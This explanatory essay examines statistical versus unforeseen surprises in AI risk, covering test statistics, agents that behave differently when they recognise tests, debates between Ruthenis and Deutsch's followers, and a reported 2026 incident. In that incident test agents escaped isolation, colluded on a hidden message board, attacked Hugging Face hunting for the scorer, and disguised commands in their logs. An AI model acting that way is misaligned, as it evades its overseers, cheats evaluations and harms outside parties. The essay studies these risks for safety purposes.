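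It is hard to know how much probability to reserve for unforeseen outcomes, and people tend to reserve too little. For example, they may put the chance of being delayed tomorrow lower than the sum of the chances they give for oversleeping, getting stuck in traffic and running into a friend. If an analyst reserves 1% and then discovers three new scenarios that deserve 2% each, the missing five percentage points have to come from the scenarios she already had. Derbyshire warns that this can lower the probability assigned to a serious known danger so much that policymakers stop paying attention to it.

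The reserve is also hard to update. If the woman draws 500 balls and all are red or black, "some other color" should become less probable, but how much less depends on how common the other color would be. If one ball in 1,000 is yellow, she had a 61% chance of seeing no yellow in 500 draws. If half the balls are yellow, she had almost no chance of that. "Some other color" covers both cases, so she can't derive a definite prediction from it to test. She also can't tell from a reserve of 1% whether the unlisted outcome would be harmless or terrible.

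The economist G. L. S. Shackle thought that a catch-all could not work with probabilities. He proposed rating each outcome by how surprised we would be if it happened, for example from 0 for "perfectly possible" to 10 for "seems impossible". These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so analysts can add a new outcome without changing the other ratings. Derbyshire recommends the method, partly because it encourages analysts to imagine further outcomes. But they can't calculate an expected loss from such ratings, and they still can't rate an outcome they haven't thought of, such as a yellow ball.

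### What 10,000 tests can show

In one situation, an observer can estimate from data how much probability to reserve. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent in 10,000 independent runs, looking for a particular failure, such as deleting a user's files, and never sees it. If the failure has a probability p on each run, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

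If an agent completes 10,000 test runs without deleting a user's files, its developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.03%. If the true rate were higher, a test of this length would have shown at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Drug regulators use the same "rule of three" for side effects that did not occur in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* stresses that such a result doesn't mean the drug is free of the side effect. Likewise, the agent may still delete files, and if people use it a million times a day, a failure rate of 0.03% means 300 deleted sets of files daily.

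Researchers can sometimes forecast rare behavior if someone has named it beforehand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the probability that each of a set of questions would lead a model to give, for example, useful instructions for making a dangerous chemical. These probabilities can be far too small for the behavior to appear in an ordinary test. But the largest of them grew in a regular way as the number of questions increased, so the researchers could use a small test to predict the results of a much larger one. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their forecasts for this kind of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Developers can use this method to anticipate rare outcomes but not unforeseen kinds of outcome, because they must first choose which behavior to measure.

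The Good–Turing estimate, which the birdwatcher used to work out her chance of seeing a new species, doesn't need such a list. Suppose the developer sorts the 10,000 runs by kind of behavior and finds 40 kinds that occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next run will show a new kind is

40 / 10,000 = 0.4%

If we pick one of the 10,000 runs at random, there is a 0.4% chance that its kind of behavior appears in none of the other 9,999, because only 40 runs showed a kind of behavior that no other run did. The next run would be compared with 10,000 runs instead of 9,999, so its chance of showing a new kind of behavior is also about 0.4%.

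This figure is over ten times the limit on deleted files, but it covers every new kind of behavior, and most of them may be harmless. It is also only an estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz that limits the error of such an estimate for any distribution. For 10,000 runs and 95% confidence, the limit is about five percentage points either way, so under the guarantee alone the true figure could be anywhere from zero to about 5.5%. The estimate is usually much closer to the true figure than that.

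Software testers already use the method with fuzzers, programs that feed other software huge numbers of slightly altered inputs to see if it crashes. *STADS* (2018) treats each path through the software as a species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, a fuzzer had found no crashes in an image library, but 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. After another 12 hours, it was a tenth of that. This estimate measures how much testing had left unexplored, although the paper notes that it covers only inputs the fuzzer can generate.

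With an AI agent, someone also has to decide what counts as a kind of behavior. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, examined recordings from motion sensors that people wore during 14 activities. When they also distinguished six sensor angles and three levels of intensity, there were 252 possible states, of which 78 appeared in the data. With a still finer division, about 95% of the probability belonged to states that had occurred fewer than five times. How much of an agent's behavior seems new therefore depends on how finely the observer divides it, from nearly all of it when the divisions are fine enough to none when the observer records only "succeeded" or "failed".

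A kind of outcome that nobody has seen may already have been listed. The 174 states missing from the sensor data are all on the list of 252, so seeing one of them would be a statistical surprise. The Good–Turing figure of 0.4% includes both kinds of surprise, so existential surprises can account for only part of it.

### When use does not resemble the test

Both figures assume that later runs resemble the tested ones. This assumption can fail if the system finds a new strategy. Suppose an agent discovers after release that it can finish a difficult job by deleting the files that cause the error, and it saves this trick in notes that later runs can read. The rate of file deletion could then jump from almost zero to 20%. The 0.03% limit was correct only for an agent without those notes. One new strategy can also make many others possible, so far more than the estimated 0.4% of runs may then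 show something new.

The fuzzer in *STADS* did something similar on a small scale. It uses what it has found to choose its next inputs. Ten minutes into one test, the statistical forecast was that it would reach 71.7% of the program's statements by the fifteen-minute mark, but it reached 83.3%.

Testing the agent with its notes switched on would help, but the runs would no longer be independent. Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a human expert who tries a hundred prompts, basing each on the answer to the last, has carried out one trial, not a hundred. By the same reasoning, 10,000 runs that share notes may be closer to one long trial than to 10,000 short ones.

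The assumption also fails if the system can tell a test from real use. Suppose an agent would delete files in 2% of the runs it takes to be real, and never in a run it recognizes as a test. If it mistakes one test in 1,000 for real use, the developer should expect 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.2 failures in 10,000 tests, and has an 82% chance of seeing none. A developer who saw none would report an upper limit of 0.03%, when the rate in real use is 2%, nearly seventy times as high. The Good–Turing estimate would miss this behavior too, because behavior that the agent shows only when it takes a run to be real would hardly ever appear among the 40 kinds that occurred once.

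Running more tests does not fix this if the agent recognizes all of them. A safe agent and a dangerous one are then equally certain to pass, so passing is not evidence either way. Kaur says that a clean test limits the harm in later use only if one adds an assumption linking the test to that use. Jones and colleagues openly make such an assumption when they draw their test questions and simulated real-world questions from the same source.

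### One instance or a rate

The two kinds of surprise call for different evidence. A single yellow ball refutes the claim that the urn contains only red and black ones, but it doesn't show how many yellow balls there are. Similarly, one original proof refutes the claim that LLMs can never produce one, however many attempts failed before it. But whether anyone can rely on LLMs for proofs depends on how often they succeed. OpenAI's October manuscripts had results on about 9% of the problems its model attempted. That is remarkable for open problems, but a mathematician with another such problem should not count on getting an answer.

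Kaur's calculations show how the same observation can be worrying on one of these questions and reassuring on the other. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one prompt out of 520. This proves that it can give one. But if we want to know whether its rate of harmful answers is 1% or 0.5%, we would expect about five at the higher rate and between two and three at the lower. Seeing only one multiplies the odds in favor of the lower rate by almost seven.

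For rarer harms, a harmful answer becomes stronger evidence than a clean result, meaning no harmful answers in 520. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, one harmful answer in 520 favors the higher rate by a factor of about 1.5, and a clean result favors the lower rate by about 1.3, so both are weak evidence. If the possible rates are 0.001% and 0.0005%, a clean result provides only 0.004 bits of evidence, while one harmful answer provides almost a full bit.

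A single example is strong evidence that a system has an ability only if the example is genuine. A proof that two separate programs have checked is almost certainly correct. A striking conversation posted online is much weaker evidence, because whoever posted it could have edited it, or the model could have copied the best lines from its training text.

### Recombination can produce both

One could match the two kinds of surprise with the two sides of the dispute about AI. On this view, a system that only recombines what people know can cause only statistical surprises, because people could in principle have listed every combination. Only a system that forms new concepts could cause existential surprises.

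Chemistry provides a counterexample. Chinese alchemists knew sulfur, charcoal and saltpeter as separate substances long before anyone mixed them into gunpowder. An alchemist with 100 substances could have listed all 161,700 ways of choosing three of them, including gunpowder's ingredients, without knowing what each combination would do. His list of possible results might have included medicines and dyes but not an explosive. Knight thought that the practically infinite variety of things in nature comes from different combinations of a limited number of properties. If so, combinations must produce a great many existential surprises.

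An outcome can involve a new concept and still be a statistical surprise, meaning a rare outcome of a kind people had foreseen. If an AI worked out a theory of quantum gravity, the theory would probably contain a concept that physicists lack today. But Altman and Deutsch have already discussed that event, so it is on people's lists of possible outcomes. Those lists don't include the theory's details, just as forecasters' lists didn't include a chain of theta lifts before the Riemann proof. Almost any event is unforeseen if one describes it in enough detail. The distinction is therefore useful only if a new kind of outcome differs from the listed ones in a way that would have changed what the observer expected or did.

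People can list at least some combinations of the ideas they have, but they can't list plans that depend on ideas nobody has yet had. So a system that forms concepts is probably more likely to cause existential surprises (unforeseen kinds of outcome) than an equally capable one that doesn't. To rule out such surprises from a system that only recombines what it has learned, we would also need to work out everything its combinations might do. In chess, every position is an arrangement of known pieces and every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, so even Deep Blue's strangest move could not lead to a new kind of result. In software, however, two programs that are safe on their own can together leak private data by a route that neither developer had considered.

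## What the distinction changes about risk

Some people think the worst danger begins when a system becomes generally intelligent, because the results of earlier safety tests may no longer apply. Others think skilled recombination is dangerous enough even without general intelligence. Followers of David Deutsch think a real general intelligence would be a person we could reason with, so they consider most of the usual fears misplaced.

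### General intelligence as a threshold

In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), the AI safety writer Thane Ruthenis argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He compares this to universal computation, where a machine can run any program once it meets a fairly low requirement, but not if it falls just short. Similarly, he thinks, a mind either can build and use any new abstraction or is limited to the ones it already has.

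Ruthenis uses a made-up word to show how much a mind can do without this ability. If you tell an LLM that vulpnftj = −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2. It has almost certainly never seen the word, but it has a template for variables and puts the word and its value into it. Ruthenis thinks LLMs do everything this way, with templates at every level up to "do mathematical reasoning". Training creates the templates, and the model can't add to them while it runs.

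If he is right, safety methods for LLMs may work only because the templates stay fixed. For example, researchers might find the part of a network that is active when the network deceives people, and attach an alarm to it. A system that can develop new ways of thinking could deceive people without using that part, so the alarm would not go off.

Ruthenis took this further in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He accepted the evidence that LLMs don't secretly plot against people, but took it as a sign that they aren't AGIs: "The same properties that guarantee their safety ensure their non-generality." He worried that a researcher would correctly conclude that LLMs are safe, then remove one of their limitations to make them more capable, without noticing that their safety depended on it. He also expected people to miss the change, because a weak AGI would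 still do most things with its old templates.

A commenter on the first post thought that if there was a threshold, computers had crossed it decades ago, since even very simple systems can run any program. On this view, people outdo other animals because language let them gradually accumulate knowledge. Ruthenis replied that people can also plan with ideas they have only just acquired. Someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe could read the rules, think for an hour and beat a machine that moves at random. But Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games for itself, and Ruthenis had already warned that a new game might resemble ones a model knows. So his example can't show whether Astra has crossed the threshold.

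A commenter on the second post thought there was about a 15% chance that AI would be able to automate research while still having to write down any complicated plan. People could then read the plans, and much of what they learn from monitoring today's models would still apply. Ruthenis conceded that his title might overstate the case, but he mostly stood by it.

### Exact and approximate general intelligence

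Ruthenis has also compared general intelligence to a mathematical function, and systems that imitate it to an approximation of that function. For example, one can approximate the sine of x by adding up terms of the series

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − …

| x | Sine of x | First three terms | First nine terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8415 | 0.8417 | 0.8415 |
| 6 | −0.279 | 34.8 | −0.275 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 25,353 | about 21 million |

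Someone who tested only values between −1 and 1 would hardly notice the difference between the sine function and its approximation. Adding terms widens the range in which the approximation works, much as scaling might widen the range in which an LLM works, but the approximation still fails badly outside its range.

The comparison is useful because it explains how two systems could pass the same tests and behave differently later. But a polynomial can't check its own answers. People also reason imprecisely, yet they use proofs and computers to check their work and get results as exact as they need. One of Ruthenis's readers pointed out that an approximate general intelligence might correct itself in the same way, or build an exact one.

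In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis predicted that LLMs would remain tools until someone found a different approach to AI, after which, by default, everyone would die within a year. He didn't expect longer reasoning to solve mathematics, and said that if it did, his other predictions might be invalid too. LLMs haven't solved mathematics, but their 2026 proofs go well beyond what he expected.

### Danger without new concepts

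A program that steered an asteroid into the Earth could cause human extinction without being intelligent at all. Ruthenis himself doubts that a system would need to innovate to kill everyone. He can imagine an approximate AGI that stays coherent long enough to carry out a plan to do so and loses coherence afterwards.

The argument that recombination is dangerous enough assumes that people already have the ideas needed to cause a catastrophe, and that a shortage of skilled labor helps prevent one. The first assumption is plainly true of weapons, since weapons of mass destruction already exist. It is also true of loss of control, because people have written at length about how an AI might deceive its developers or evade their monitoring. If a model can supply skilled work cheaply, it removes some of the protection that the labor shortage provides, without needing any new ideas.

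AI research is the case with the most evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

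A one-time doubling of speed is very different from progress that keeps accelerating. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a loop in which better models do more research work, which raises the total research effort and produces better models. As an invented example, suppose an improvement of 10 points leads to another of 8, then 6.4, each 0.8 times the last. The improvements add up to about 50 points and then practically stop. If each is instead 1.2 times the last, they keep growing until something else limits them. Nobody knows the real ratio. Davidson now expects full automation of AI research sooner than he did, but thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could still keep the loop from accelerating.

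One objection is that learned search works best when a program can check each step. An AI trying to seize power would get slow and ambiguous feedback, and one serious mistake could expose its plan. Ruthenis guessed that an LLM would have to be about the size of a planet to cause extinction, but his guess rests on a low opinion of LLMs' abilities that the past year's results have undermined.

A better objection is that people can prepare for dangers they have listed. If the danger comes from known kinds of weapon or attack, governments can restrict materials and companies can monitor requests. This makes the risk from recombination easier to reduce, if they take these precautions.

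### A person and a moral peer

Deutsch claims that people are universal explainers, and his followers infer that a real AGI would be one too, and therefore a person with the same rights as anyone else. In their view, moral progress depends on better explanations, just as scientific progress does, so a mind that understood the world better than we do should also understand better why murder is wrong. They think confining such a mind would be unjust and the surest way to make it an enemy. They don't expect today's LLMs to become such minds, because they think LLMs only rearrange what people have written.

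Humans are universal explainers, and their history is not reassuring. Ruthenis points out that people have fought bitterly over tiny differences in values, as in the persecution of heretics, and that people from cultures that developed apart have often refused to see each other as human. Deutsch's followers can reply that better explanations eventually reduced such cruelty, but that took centuries and came too late for the victims. Someone can also fully understand why other people object to being killed and still not care.

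If their argument against forecasting is right, they can't predict what a new kind of mind will conclude about us. Following Popper, they say that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail means already having made it.

If an AGI were a person, locking it in a test environment and erasing its memories would need a justification that no one asks for today. But societies also limit what any person may do, and they would not give a human newcomer sole control of an army, even one with excellent moral arguments.

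### An illustrative calculation

The formula below separates the risk that tests have measured from the risk they may have missed. In the earlier example, 10,000 clean test runs limited an agent's failure rate to about 0.03%, provided that later use resembled the tests. Let q be the probability that the system can act in ways nobody foresaw, and r its failure rate if it can. Then

total risk = (1 − q) × 0.03% + q × r

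With q = 5% and r = 1%, this is

0.95 × 0.03% + 0.05 × 1% = 0.0285% + 0.05% = 0.0785%

The second part accounts for almost two-thirds of the risk, even though the agent probably can't act in unforeseen ways. When r is 1%, the second part is larger than the first if q is above about 2.9%.

The 5% and the 1% are invented. The 0.03% follows from a real formula, but it is an upper limit, not an estimate, and the test runs behind it are hypothetical. Other guesses give very different results. For example, the second part is 0.001% with q = 1% and r = 0.1%, but 2% with q = 20% and r = 10%. The formula shows which quantities matter, but its result here is not a measure of the risk from a real system.

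More testing mainly lowers the first part. After 100,000 clean runs, the limit would be 0.003%, but the total would fall only from 0.0785% to about 0.053%. Containment means measures that work whatever the agent tries, such as keeping it away from important systems. If better containment cut r from 1% to 0.1% without the extra testing, the total would fall to 0.0335%.

Tests can also lower q if a system with unforeseen abilities would probably reveal them. Let d be the chance that it would. After clean tests, Bayes' rule gives

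new q = q × (1 − d) / (1 − q × d)

If d is 50%, q falls from 5% to about 2.6%. If the agent recognizes tests, or if it would develop new strategies only after months of use, d is close to zero and q hardly changes.

The three positions amount to different guesses about these numbers. Ruthenis expects r to become very high once a system crosses the threshold. People who think recombination is dangerous enough by itself expect serious failures even if q is zero, because tests on ordinary tasks don't measure how much a model could help a terrorist. Deutsch's followers put q near zero for LLMs and r fairly low for a real AGI that we treat well.

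The formula also gives every failure equal weight. An AI that occasionally deletes files is a nuisance, but even a tiny chance of extinction, or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's future, would be an existential risk. Developers can't learn from repeated failures of that kind. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* describes the difficulty as ensuring that an AI's motivations carry over safely to new situations "on the first safety-critical try". This is a problem even if general intelligence comes gradually.

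### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on very hard cybersecurity tasks, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. These figures come from *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra was one of the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems.

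The agents were trying to get a good score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board were among those 198. The agents had already found a way to cheat to get the answers, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got them. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

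This was broadly a statistical surprise for OpenAI. Developers have known for at least a decade that trained systems find unintended ways to earn rewards. OpenAI recalls a program for a boat-racing game that learned to hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race. The company had also isolated its agents, so it had presumably considered that they might misuse a connection.

The people running the tests seem not to have foreseen that separate agents would become a group. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about it, and on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the affected system for security reasons. This incidentally erased the messages, and within days the agents had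 set up a new board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for that response did not know about the first board.

Cotra's list of possibilities also left out what had actually happened. Before the investigation, she thought that a few agents might have escaped separately, that one agent might have started several others, or that OpenAI might have set up the test for a group. She was also surprised that agents gave up their own chances of success to help the group, and that some disguised their actions in the records. In about 7% of the transcripts she and her colleagues studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another.

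Yet other people had for years considered it possible that AI systems would cooperate against people's wishes. One critic of Ruthenis's 2023 post called the idea that AIs would coordinate especially well a standard argument for AI risk, and dismissed it. A reader of Cotra's post said the incident was no surprise at all. So the incident was an existential surprise for at least some of the people closest to it, who had not conceived of this kind of outcome, but not for the field as a whole. This mattered in practice, because staff who had expected agents to pool their work would have had a reason to treat the first messages as an emergency.

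Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agents needed a new concept. They combined cheating, hacking and division of labor, which people had already described in detail. OpenAI thinks the agents began communicating without authorization because they generalized from training that allowed agents to cooperate. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. The incident is therefore good evidence that recombination can cause serious harm, but not that it can cause a catastrophe.

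The agents' behavior fits poorly with Ruthenis's view. If they were below his threshold for general intelligence, then systems below it can pursue goals that nobody gave them and conceal what they do. If they were above it, general intelligence arrived without the sudden jump in danger that he expected. He could answer that his 2023 assurances applied only to the training methods of the time, but in 2025 he had taken reinforcement learning into account and still expected LLMs to remain tools that fail outside familiar tasks.

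The incident doesn't fit the Deutsch school's picture either. Even if the agents were only tools, it shows that tools can do damage that no human directed. The agents behaved generously towards one another but not towards Hugging Face, and some continued the attack after noting in their reasoning that it was probably unauthorized.

Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months, agents will probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. "More than halfway" is her impression, and the later steps are much more speculative than the first. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have now all reported that models broke into real systems during testing, so developers can begin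 to measure how often such break-ins happen.

### Decisions that depend on the label

A few decisions depend on whether a system is an AGI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. Anyone who wanted to hold OpenAI to that promise would have to agree with the company on a definition of AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft once had a similar problem.

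If Deutsch is right that general intelligence makes a system a person, whether an AI deserves rights would also depend on whether it counts as an AGI. For people who tie moral status to the capacity to suffer, it would depend on consciousness instead. If Ruthenis is right, developers need to know when a system becomes an AGI so they can stop relying on older safety evidence. Each of these decisions depends on a different meaning of "AGI", so a single announcement that AGI has arrived can't settle them all.

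### Decisions that depend on measured capabilities

Developers can make most safety decisions without settling whether a model has general intelligence. Leading developers publish safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are dangerous abilities that require the company to have specific protections in place before it continues developing or releasing a model. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, tracked abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon needs the same safeguards whether it formed new concepts or recombined old ones.

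OpenAI followed this logic after July. It isolated its agents more strictly, restricted their internet access and used more computing power to monitor their reasoning. It cited the incident and Astra's capabilities, not a judgment that Astra was an AGI.

The break-in also exposed a weakness of capability thresholds. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to test what its models could do and which safeguards they would need, and the harm occurred during those tests. For models this capable, a developer has to predict a test's result before running it and choose the protections accordingly.

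Such forecasts go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November report, measure a model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. On largely software-based tasks it is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. If that continued for a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of

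2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10

to about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. A framework that set a threshold at 160 hours, about a month of work, would reach it in a little over nine months. An annual review could miss it.

Models do less well at AI research tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Doubters would expect these results from systems that recombine well but can't tell which new ideas are worth pursuing. The results would also make sense if developers had simply had less success training models on work that is hard to grade.

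Either way, the results bear on how soon AI could automate its own development. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, also from METR, notes that some economic models predict years of progress in months once this happens, and that developers have identified it as a key capability to monitor. Anyone setting a threshold for this capability has to measure judgment as well as coding. If AI systems are fast at everything except choosing what to work on, a few human researchers could make those choices, and the rest of the work could still speed up greatly.

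Capability thresholds cover only abilities that someone has thought to name. A framework could add a rule that staff must pause a run whenever agents do something the safety plan doesn't cover. Most of the alarms would be false, but if new kinds of behavior appeared in 0.4% of runs, as in the earlier example, a thousand runs would set off about four alarms, which seems manageable. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to stop and investigate the message board in May, more than a month before the agents reached Hugging Face.
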